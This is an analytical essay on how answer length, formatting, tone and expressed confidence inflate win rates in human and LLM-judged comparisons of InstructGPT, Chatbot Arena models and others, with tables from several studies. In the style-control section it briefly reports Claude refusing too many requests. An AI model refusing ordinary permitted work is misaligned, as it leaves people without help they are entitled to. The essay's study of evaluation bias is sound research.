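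Much of the later research on length uses AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. In its standard form, GPT-4 writes the baseline answers and judges other models' answers against them. The length-controlled version, from 2024, works much like OpenAI's 2020 adjustment. It fits a regression to the judge's choices and removes the part that depends on length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, describe the adjusted win rate as closer to human preference than the raw one, but their own experiments are less favorable to it.

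In one of these experiments, researchers had GPT-4 answer the instructions within five ranges of length, then judge those answers against its ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Range of words requested | Average length in words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
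| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The same model could win anywhere from 21% to 71% of the time, depending on how much it wrote. Over the first four rows, the adjustment narrowed this range from about 50 points to about 10. It worked badly for the longest answers, whose adjusted win rate fell to 36%. Even before the adjustment, these won slightly less often than the 700-word answers, so extra length had stopped helping, but the regression seems to have kept subtracting for it.

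We can also estimate γ from this table by dividing the log-odds of each raw win rate by the logarithm of the length ratio. The answers averaging 146, 541 and 708 words give values between 1.3 and 1.5, nearly three times the 0.5 used in the invented example. Length can therefore matter a great deal when GPT-4 is the judge, although the estimate includes the effect of any useful content in the extra words.

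### Human raters on the same answers

Hu and colleagues also asked 25 technology workers who knew about language models to compare pairs of answers to the same instructions, shown side by side in random order. For each of three models, the researchers collected a concise set of answers and a detailed one, and compared both sets with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

People responded at least as strongly as GPT-4 did to the difference between a concise answer and a detailed one. When GPT-4 wrote the answers, asking for detail instead of concision raised its win rate by 51 points with human raters and by 50 points with GPT-4 as judge. The increases were 40 and 40 points for Llama 3 70B, and 36 and 30 for Qwen1.5 72B. In one example the researchers give, though, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 chose an answer of several hundred words while people chose a shorter one.

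Human raters and GPT-4 differed more when the researchers matched answer lengths directly. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer whose length falls in the same 200-word range, so it needs no regression to adjust for length. The table shows how GPT-4 did when asked for detail, and when given a longer "quality enhancement" prompt that asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer.

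| GPT-4's answers and their opponent | Human raters | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answers, ordinary opponent | 61.6% | 65.8% |
| Detailed answers, opponent of similar length | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality enhancement, ordinary opponent | 66.7% | 70.2% |
| Quality enhancement, opponent of similar length | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Matching the lengths removed about half of these answers' lead with human raters and about two thirds of their lead with GPT-4, measured in log-odds. These reductions include the effects of both length and whatever the extra words contained.

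The same benchmark includes Tülu 2, a family of open models that allows a comparison closer to the one between InstructGPT and its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. The Tülu 2 models went through SFT, and some versions then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. After DPO, the average answer was 39% to 45% longer.

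| Size of Tülu 2 | Win rate before and after DPO, ordinary opponent | Win rate before and after DPO, opponent of similar length | Reduction in DPO's gain (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% | 47% |
| 13B | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% | 44% |
| 70B | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% | 33% |

GPT-4 judged these answers. Preference training still helped at every model size once the lengths were similar, but its apparent benefit shrank by between a third and a half. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar reduction, one third, with human labelers, despite using different tasks and training methods. The reductions would look smaller (32%, 21% and 16%) if the gain were measured in percentage points instead of log-odds, because all these models lost most of their comparisons.

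### What the extra words contain

One objection to all of these adjustments is that length is partly a mediator, so equalizing lengths also removes credit for useful content.

Hu and colleagues tried to separate content from length by dividing the quality of an answer into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information the answer contains. They estimated information mass with an entropy measure computed from the text. In the experiment with word limits, the longest answers had six times as many words as the shortest but only about 25% more information by this measure.

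The researchers then tested answers that were longer without being more informative. With GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4's answer repeated three times lost to the original more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail lost by a wide margin. The judge therefore preferred longer answers when they contained more information, up to a point, and not for their length alone.

This partly supports the mediator objection. An entropy measure can show that a text contains more varied material, but not whether the material is true or whether anyone wanted it. Someone who asks whether a tweet is offensive may be worse off with a 600-word answer, even if it contains much more information.

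In the summarization study, Stiennon and colleagues had human labelers rate two kinds of news summary on a scale from 1 to 7. The first three sentences of the article scored 6.23, and the highlights that the news site had published with it scored 5.54. But the three sentences were also 50% longer. Using a regression, the researchers estimated that they would score 5.68 at the same length as the highlights, so length seemed to explain about 80% of the difference.

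The researchers were surprised that the highlights had done so poorly, and read some of the labelers' judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, labelers had preferred the three sentences by at least three points, and excluding them would have narrowed the gap by about half a point. In 13 of the 20, the highlights omitted one of the article's key points, often because the site had written them for readers who had seen the headline. In 10, the highlights included information that wasn't in the article.

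Most of the gap that the regression attributed to length came from a few summaries with serious faults. A missing key point is a good reason to prefer the longer summary, and invented information is a fault at any length. Someone who saw only the adjusted scores would conclude that the two kinds of summary were nearly equal, but the labelers and researchers who read the summaries found otherwise.

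Length may also explain part of the feedback models' advantage on Reddit posts. Labelers rated these models above the supervised models for accuracy, coherence and coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes). The largest improvement was in coverage, which is hard to increase without using more words.

But adjusting for length can also be a mistake, as it would be in the shopping-list example. InstructGPT's answer is longer than GPT-3's mainly because it contains the list that the prompt asked for, while GPT-3 only adds a last step to the recipe. InstructGPT's answer is also longer for a bad reason, because its list specifies eight zucchini and a pound of beef, quantities that appear nowhere in the recipe. The labeler's own list has nine ingredients and no quantities.

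In the invented example, where the raw win rate is 70% and the adjusted rate is 65%, suppose that 0.3 of the length coefficient of 0.5 comes from useful content and 0.2 from labelers mistaking length for effort. Removing only the second part gives a win rate of 68%. The fully adjusted rate therefore underestimates how much better the answers were, and the raw rate overestimates it. The regression alone can't separate the two parts, because they affect labelers' choices in the same way. Researchers need additional evidence, such as labelers' ratings of whether each sentence was needed.

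AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate estimates how often a model's answers would win if the answers compared were equally long, so it need not match the choices of human raters who saw answers of unequal length. Hu and colleagues nonetheless criticize it for differing so much from those choices. GPT-4's concise answers, for example, have a length-controlled win rate of 35%, but people preferred them only 11% of the time.

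A fairer test compares the adjusted figures with human choices between answers of similar length. The average discrepancy across the three models and three answer styles tested then falls from 13.6 points to 8.3. It is under 6 points for GPT-4's concise answers but remains around 20 for those of the other two models, so part of the criticism still holds. The human comparisons aren't perfectly matched for length either, because answers of 40 and 180 words fall in the same range.

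### How much longer would InstructGPT's answers need to be?

Nobody can calculate a length-controlled win rate for InstructGPT without the lengths of the answers that OpenAI's labelers compared. But we can calculate how much longer its answers would have had to be for length to explain its whole lead. Setting the adjusted log-odds to zero gives a length ratio of e^(log-odds / γ).

| Length coefficient γ | Ratio needed to explain the 85% | Ratio needed to explain the 71% |
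|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the invented example) | 32 times as long | 6 times as long |
| 1.4 (GPT-4 judging its own answers) | 3.5 times as long | 1.9 times as long |

Length alone seems unlikely to explain the 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3. Even with the larger coefficient, InstructGPT's answers would have had to be three and a half times as long as GPT-3's to produce that preference, even though GPT-3 often failed to stop. Among the five printed samples, only the shopping list comes close to that ratio. OpenAI also instructed its labelers not to reward length for its own sake, which probably made their γ smaller than GPT-4's.

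Length could more easily explain InstructGPT's 71% win rate against GPT-3 with its few-shot prefix. If the example answers in the prefix were short, GPT-3 would have tended to write short answers too, and InstructGPT's could easily have been about twice as long. The paper includes none of the answers GPT-3 gave with the prefix. With a γ as large as GPT-4's, a length ratio of two would explain the whole lead. With a γ of 0.5, correcting for that ratio would lower the win rate only from 71% to 63%, and some of that reduction would remove credit for things customers wanted in the answer.

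## How much of a preference comes from format and tone?

Two answers of the same length can still differ in layout, register and expressed confidence. An answer's layout is its use of paragraphs, lists, headings, bold type or emoji. Its register is its voice, such as that of a polite assistant, a textbook or a forum post. Its expressed confidence is how sure it sounds, which need not match how likely it is to be right.

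Layout could have helped InstructGPT only a little in 2022, because model outputs were mostly plain text. A tuned model might write tidier paragraphs or a numbered list, but not bold headings or emoji. Register and confidence probably mattered more. OpenAI had asked labelers to imagine a customer assistant, and GPT-3 often didn't sound like one at all. Nearly all of today's chatbots use an assistant's voice, so comparisons between them depend more on layout and on how warm or enthusiastic the answers are.

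### The cannonball and the pumpkin

One sample prompt in the InstructGPT paper is a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in, because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed factors such as the cannonball's weight and distance from the pumpkin, and gave possible outcomes ranging from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues think the pumpkin would very likely explode, and they present InstructGPT's answer as an example of too much hedging.

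The InstructGPT researchers suspect that their own instructions were partly responsible for the model's hedging. They had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Labelers may therefore have favored hedged answers in general, the reward model would have learned to score such answers highly, and reinforcement learning would have taught InstructGPT to hedge. The researchers could have tested this explanation by training a second reward model on rankings from labelers without that instruction, but they didn't.

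If they are right, the same instruction could also have helped InstructGPT in the evaluation, because labelers who had learned to reward humility were judging a model trained to show it. This hardly matters in the pumpkin example, because GPT-3's answer is absurd. It would matter more when GPT-3 gave a plain, correct answer and InstructGPT gave the same answer with qualifications.

Hedged wording can also look like humility to a labeler even when the response shows poor judgment. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. It added that no hard scientific evidence supports such theories, but it never pointed out that the question makes no sense.

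### Errors in confident answers

People who are not told to reward humility tend to penalize it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five tuned models answer how-to questions, summarize news articles and write product descriptions. They added hidden instructions to sound authoritative and persuasive for some answers, and cautious and uncertain for others. Crowd workers, who were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked which answers contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

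| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers found a factual error | The researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The error rates that crowd workers reported were in the reverse order of the researchers'. The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where the researchers found the most. Their reported rate was over half the researchers' for cautious answers, but less than a tenth for authoritative answers.

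The models wrote new answers under each instruction, so the content changed along with the tone. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 answers per row, so the differences within their column could easily be partly noise. The researchers also weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis. The evidence is much clearer that crowd workers missed most of the errors, and missed more of them when the answer was worded confidently.

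A separate group of crowd workers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and another rated how assertive each answer was. The two ratings had a 0.68 correlation, which doesn't establish whether assertiveness raised the quality ratings or good answers sounded more assertive. But the cautious answers received the worst ratings, even though the researchers had found the fewest factual errors in them.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, the model they single out as trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They consider this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and InstructGPT's hedging suggests that whether RLHF makes a model more or less assertive depends on what labelers are told to reward.

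For the same reason, it isn't clear whether expressed confidence favored InstructGPT or GPT-3 in OpenAI's comparison. The humility rule favored InstructGPT, but GPT-3 could state falsehoods with complete confidence, and a labeler might have believed them on a subject less familiar than pumpkins.

GPT-3 was probably also at a disadvantage when OpenAI's labelers checked replies for specific faults, because going off topic may have made its replies seem worse in other ways. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowd workers an answer to a different question. The workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, although their instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor first impression seems to have lowered their opinion of the answer's other qualities.

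### Models that learned to sound like ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found an unusually wide gap between how much fine-tuning improved a model's style and how much it improved its knowledge. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, taken mainly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

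The table compares the imitation models' style with their scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The test scores are for models with 13 billion parameters.

| Measure | Base model | Imitation model | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Natural Questions score | 20 | 15 | 31 |

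(ChatGPT scores only 83% on the first measure because the researchers compared one sample of its answers with another.)

The imitation models had copied ChatGPT's manner almost completely, but their test score had moved further from ChatGPT's. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model each explain how one machine learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers have an opening overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but every difference the imitation model lists is wrong. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that this style easily deceives raters who lack expert knowledge or the time to check.

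The fall from 20 to 15 may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. The test requires an exact match with a short answer, so a chatty reply can fail even if it contains the right name. The researchers suspect a conflict between conversational training and the format of such tests. However, the models also failed to improve on tests of coding and academic knowledge.

Style alone may not explain the raters' preferences. The imitation models were a real improvement for users because they stayed on task, while the base models often failed to follow instructions. The researchers also removed coding prompts, where wrong answers are often easiest to expose, because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. Still, the experiment shows that fine-tuning can bring a model close to ChatGPT in human ratings without making it more knowledgeable. InstructGPT was trained differently, since its labelers wrote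 and ranked answers with some attention to truth, but a high win rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

### When the assistant's voice doesn't fit

An assistant's voice suits answering a question better than writing a short story. Milička and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch by having models continue human-written English texts and comparing each continuation with what the human author had written next. To compare them, they counted 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and combined them into six dimensions, one of which runs from narrative to non-narrative writing.

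Of all the models tested, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts. Its average shift in style was comparable to the difference between the first and second parts of a human text. The tuned version failed completely on some texts and wrote continuations with nearly the same, highly informational profile. The chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo differed in style from the text-completion version mainly in fiction, and hardly at all in press and academic writing.

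The finding suggests that a tuned model's style helps on some prompts and hurts on others, though nobody rated these continuations, and a reader might well prefer the tuned version's style to the original author's. Nearly half of the prompts that OpenAI's customers wrote were for open-ended generation, which includes fiction. If labelers judged a story by how much it resembled an assistant's work, they would have rewarded InstructGPT for a style its customers might not have wanted.

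Register also depends on the prompt. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long instructions OpenAI had used to set up ChatGPT, its style was closer to that of the GPT-4 models than to its own style under a short instruction. This fits the earlier finding that URIAL's styled examples could give a base model much of a chatbot's manner.

### Lists, bold type and emoji

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) looked for format preferences in about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and in several sets of choices by GPT-4. They compared how often each feature appeared in preferred and rejected answers, and concluded that both people and GPT-4 favor longer answers, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4's preferences were usually stronger, and it also favored emoji and links, which people did not.

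The evidence from human preferences is weaker than it seems. For example, 18.5% of the answers people preferred contained an exclamation mark, compared with 15.8% of the answers they rejected, a relative difference of about 17%. But the preferred answers were also 20% longer, which could account for nearly all of that difference. Better models may also use more formatting, so people could prefer their answers for reasons unrelated to formatting.

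The researchers used a stronger method to test GPT-4 and several reward models. They took answers that contained a format feature and removed only that feature, producing 200 pairs per feature with otherwise identical text. A judge with no preference about format should choose the original about half the time.

| Feature in the original answer | GPT-4 Turbo | ArmoRM (reward model) | OffsetBias (reward model) |
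|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 90% | 98% | 78% |
| List | 76% | 51% | 84% |
| Emoji | 87% | 55% | 28% |
| Exclamation mark | 81% | 35% | 38% |
| Affirmative tone | 89% | 29% | 31% |

GPT-4 preferred every kind of decoration. The two reward models also preferred bold type but differed from GPT-4 on exclamation marks and tone. OffsetBias, a version of an older reward model retrained to reduce several biases, had a stronger preference for lists than the older model's 69%. Researchers who replace human labelers with a language model therefore get different format preferences, which vary by model.

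A very small amount of data can create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 71,600 pairs after deleting every sample that contained bold type or a list. It scored responses with lists higher 51% of the time, which is close to chance. When they added about 500 pairs that favored lists (0.7% of the data), that figure rose to 77.5%. They then used their reward models to train a chat model, which used more bold type and lists than before. OpenAI suspected that hedging arose in the same way, with labels shaping the reward model and the reward model shaping behavior.

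### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes style control, an adjustment the Chatbot Arena team introduced that year. Style control extends the kind of regression OpenAI had used to adjust for summary length.

The calculation starts with the votes. For each one, the researchers record which two models competed, which of them won, and four properties of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. They express each difference between the answers as a share of the total:

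(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. After putting the four differences on a common scale, the researchers add them to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The z terms are the four differences, and each coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The researchers find the model scores and coefficients that best fit all the votes at once. They then rank the models by their scores alone, as if every pair of answers had matched in style.

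Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the common scale is in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win an otherwise even comparison 56% of the time. An answer one standard deviation higher on lists would win 51% of the time. When the researchers left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain them.

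The rankings nevertheless changed a good deal.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Neighboring models on the leaderboard often have very similar scores, so a small adjustment can move one past several others. The top model stayed first under every adjustment. Style control therefore affects a close ranking much more than it would affect a lead as large as InstructGPT's.

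The adjustment's four terms also omit things that voters care about, such as refusals. GPT-4o-mini's high rank had surprised many people, and the Interconnects post *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes its wins over Claude partly to its lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing too many requests. A deeper problem, which LMSYS acknowledges, is that the analysis is observational. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step will be longer and may also be more accurate, and the regression would credit some of its wins to length.

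In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added the number of emoji and the emotional tone of each answer to the analysis. A language model classified tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. In Arena's data, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except the mildly negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun and prefer one that does.

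The 64% gives a rough estimate of how much tone could have mattered in 2022. It equals 0.58 in log-odds. If tone alone gave InstructGPT an advantage of that size over GPT-3, removing it would lower InstructGPT's win rate from 85% to 76%, or from 71% to 58% against GPT-3 with its few-shot prefix. These reductions are probably too large, because the 64% includes the effect of any other differences between cheerful and neutral answers, InstructGPT's printed samples are calm, and the prefix may already have given GPT-3 an assistant's tone.

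### The Llama 4 dispute

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it tested how far tuning for human preference could take a model on the Arena leaderboard. Llama 4 Maverick appeared in second place, but the ranked model was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one Meta released to the public. The announcement mentioned this, though readers could easily overlook it. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Willison first reported the ranking as the released model's and later added a correction.

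The Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, with the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena complained that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a change to the leaderboard's rules. Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimized for chat. Despite its headline, Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized models.

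The Arena then added the released version. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place. The two versions have different weights and may differ in substance as well as style, so we can't attribute the whole drop from second place to emoticons and formatting. But Chen and colleagues found that the experimental version fell in the rankings once they adjusted for style and sentiment, so these features seem to explain part of its success.

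### When style reveals which model wrote the answer

Style control works better on the Arena than it could have worked for InstructGPT, because the Arena compares many models with many combinations of style and ability, while OpenAI's headline result compares just two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, October 2026) contains a proof that helps explain the difficulty of controlling for style, although the paper is about training models rather than evaluating them.

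They consider data in which one fixed model always supplies the "chosen" answer and another always supplies the "rejected" one. Suppose the first model uses some feature, such as a numbered list, with probability p, and the second uses it with probability q. Someone who knows nothing else could guess that the answer with the list is the chosen one, and flip a coin if both or neither have a list. If p is larger than q, the guess is right with probability

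p(1 − q) + ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = ½ + ½(p − q)

If one model uses lists in 60% of its responses and the other in 10%, a rater who guesses which model wrote a response by checking for a list will be right 75% of the time. Collecting more data from the same two models doesn't reduce the bias this difference causes. The bias can also depend on the kind of prompt. If one model uses more lists than the other in mathematics but fewer elsewhere, the overall difference may look small even though the difference within each subject is large.

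Curci and colleagues then tried this on answers to school mathematics problems. They labeled the larger model's answers as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without asking people which they preferred. They gave a simple classifier 11 formatting features, such as bold type and hash marks, and excluded length. It scored a random chosen answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% of the time for another. The classifier had learned to distinguish the models by their formatting, with no information about whether the mathematics was right.

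It is hard to adjust InstructGPT's win rate for style by regression, because style also indicates which model wrote the response. Even if labelers preferred InstructGPT only because it answered the question, every stylistic habit that distinguished it from GPT-3 would still predict their choices. The regression can separate style from substance only where the two models sometimes write in each other's style, and there are few such cases if a classifier can tell the models apart nearly every time.

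### Is good style part of a good answer?

One could argue that researchers shouldn't adjust for style at all, because clear layout and a suitable tone are part of being helpful. A numbered list is easier to follow while cooking than a long paragraph, and a model that answers a company's customers needs to be polite. LMSYS partly accepts this, noting that for human preference "it’s not just what you say, but how you say it".

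The reply persuasively defends the claim that customers got better answers from InstructGPT. For that claim, tidy formatting and a polite tone are mediators, like useful extra length. They are still confounds for a claim about capability, because a model can acquire them without becoming more capable, as the imitation models did.

The argument that format and tone make an answer more useful is stronger for layout than for confidence. A reader can see whether a list makes a recipe easier to follow. But a confident tone implies that the answer is reliable, and a reader who can't check the facts has to take that on trust. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that people do trust confident answers, even when they shouldn't. Confidence and hedging help only when they match the answer's accuracy. InstructGPT's hedging about the pumpkin, for example, made its answer less useful.

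Some evidence also suggests that format affects quick overall judgments more than considered ones. In UltraFeedback, one of the data sets Zhang and colleagues examined, GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the scores were then averaged. Format preferences were weaker there than in data based on a single overall choice, and exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected answers. If formatting made answers much more helpful, we would expect the preference for it to persist when these qualities are scored separately. However, the judge was a language model, and the data sets also differed in their prompts.

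Style is also easy to change. A customer who wants lists can usually get them with a short request, but no request will supply knowledge the model lacks. A win from layout is therefore worth less to customers than an equally large win from greater knowledge, even if both are real.

### Rewriting only the style

An experiment can separate style from substance in a way that regression can't. Researchers would rewrite each answer in a different style, keeping the same facts and reasoning, then randomly assign which version a labeler sees. In ordinary data, good answers may be tidier because stronger models or more careful reasoning improve both content and presentation. Random assignment removes that link, so any difference in how often labelers prefer the two versions must come from the rewriting.

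For InstructGPT, this would mean comparing its answers with GPT-3's after putting both in the same style. Suppose InstructGPT's win rate then fell from 85% to 75%. Its lead in log-odds would have fallen from 1.73 to 1.10, so style would account for about 37% of the original lead. Testing each model's content in both styles would be best, because the effects of content and style may not add up. For example, a confident tone might help a wrong answer more than a right one.

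Several experiments already described come close to this design. Zhang and colleagues changed only the format, but used GPT-4 and reward models as judges. Hosking and colleagues used human judges, but generated new answers instead of rewriting old ones. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowd workers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, answers with factual errors sometimes received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This shows that judges can put presentation above accuracy, but a short answer may also leave out something the reader needs.

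Rewriting an answer to change its format or tone can also change its content. Turning a paragraph into a list can remove the words that connect one point to the next. If a language model does the rewriting, it may add details, as GPT-4 did when it rewrote people's image prompts. Confidence is the hardest to isolate, because changing "the pumpkin might explode" to "the pumpkin will explode" changes the claim. Researchers could partly solve this by using only answers they know to be right or wrong, and measuring the effect of confidence separately for the right and wrong answers.

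The method also can't be applied to many of GPT-3's worst failures. GPT-3 responded to the request about the moon landing with four more requests, so there was no explanation to rewrite in a friendlier tone. A rewriter would have to supply one, and labelers would then be judging the rewriter's knowledge. The experiment could therefore measure the effect of style only on prompts for which GPT-3 produced some kind of answer, where InstructGPT's lead was probably already smaller.

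## Do the preferred answers do the task better?

Even if researchers could give two models' answers the same style, a labeler's preference would still decide the winner. Some measures depend less on taste, such as whether an answer attempts the right task, matches a known correct answer, or works when run. These measures bear differently on the three claims that people have based on InstructGPT's win rate: that customers got better answers, that the model follows intent better, and that it is more capable.

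### The labelers' yes-or-no judgments

Ouyang and colleagues show most of the labelers' yes-or-no judgments only in charts, but OpenAI's announcement gives exact figures for one question. Labelers considered 81% of GPT-3's answers appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88% of the SFT model's and 90% of InstructGPT's. The largest GPT-3 lost 85 of every 100 comparisons with InstructGPT. If the 81% figure holds for that model, at most 19 of those losses involved an inappropriate answer, so labelers must usually have preferred InstructGPT for some other reason.

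On tasks such as summarizing, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more often, but the labels on the paper's chart stop at 60%, so even the tuned models apparently broke them fairly often. Ouyang and colleagues note that InstructGPT gets worse when a request combines several constraints, such as listing ten movies made in the 1930s and set in France.

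These labels are more specific than a ranking, but they aren't independent of it. The same people gave both, one after the other, and a labeler who has just marked an answer as failing the instruction is unlikely to rank it first. The labels support the claims about usefulness and intent but provide little evidence about capability.

### How many wins came from GPT-3 not attempting the task?

Suppose that GPT-3 fails to attempt a share f of the tasks and loses all of those comparisons. If InstructGPT wins a share w of the rest, its overall win rate is

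W = f + (1 − f)w, so w = (W − f) / (1 − f)

If W = 85% and f = 30% (an invented figure), then w is 0.55 / 0.70, or about 79%. The table gives w for other values of f.

| Tasks GPT-3 fails to attempt | InstructGPT's win rate on the rest |
|---|---|
| 10% | 83% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 40% | 75% |
| 70% | 50% |

The published charts give only a range for f. The axis labels for attempting the correct instruction run from 60% to 90%, and the chart covers every model at three sizes. GPT-3 did worse than the tuned models, so it probably failed to attempt between 10% and 40% of the tasks. GPT-3 would have had to fail to attempt 70% for the two models to be evenly matched on the tasks it did attempt, and the chart rules that out.

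The win rates in the right-hand column are minimums because they assume that InstructGPT won every time GPT-3 failed to attempt the task. InstructGPT sometimes failed too, and if it lost any of those comparisons, it must have won more of the others. If it failed on a third of the tasks that GPT-3 failed on, and labelers split evenly when both models failed, its win rate on the tasks GPT-3 did attempt would be 86% instead of 79%.

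The few-shot prefix probably improved the answers that GPT-3 was already attempting, perhaps by getting it to stop sooner. If the prefix had only turned failures into ordinary attempts, the calculation predicts that InstructGPT would still have won about 79% of the time, but it won 71%. This inference is weaker if GPT-3 failed on 40% of the tasks, because the predicted win rate is then 75%, and the difference between 75% and 71% is within the margin of error.

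The full 85% is still the right figure for the claim that customers got better answers. The 79% is closer to a comparison of ability, though labelers' tastes still affect it.

### Following an instruction to be offensive

One of Ouyang and colleagues' tests measures, without labelers, how strongly a model responds to an instruction. Models completed sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts under three conditions: no instruction, an instruction to be polite and respectful, and an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible. A program called the Perspective API then scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

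| Model | Told to be respectful | No instruction | Told to be offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.285 |
| InstructGPT 1.3B | 0.179 | 0.228 | 0.263 |
| InstructGPT 175B | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.400 |

Without an instruction, the three models were about equally toxic. Changing the instruction from respectful to offensive raised the toxicity score of the 175B GPT-3 by 0.05 and that of the large InstructGPT by 0.20. The 1.3B InstructGPT's score rose by 0.08, more than GPT-3's, even though the model is much smaller.

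This is good evidence for the intent claim, because the program scored the outputs independently of OpenAI's labeling rules and the task was sentence completion, which suits a base model. It is also a warning that following intent can include following harmful instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues call perhaps InstructGPT's greatest limitation.

### Tests with reference answers

Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models on standard language tests, where a program compares each answer with a correct one. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, HellaSwag asks for the most plausible ending to a description, and RTE asks whether a statement follows from a passage. The table compares the two 175B models when their prompts included several worked examples, except for the last column, which gives InstructGPT's lead when the prompts included none.

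| Test | GPT-3, with examples | InstructGPT, with examples | InstructGPT's lead, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 69.9 | −4.5 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 33.3 | −12.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 36.8 | −4.6 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 82.0 | +2.6 |
| RTE | 61.4 | 76.5 | +10.5 |

With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and RTE, worse on DROP and translation, and about the same on SQuADv2. These scores wouldn't lead a reader to expect that labelers would prefer InstructGPT 85% of the time. They are weak evidence that tuning made GPT-3 generally more capable, but they don't suggest that it made the model much worse.

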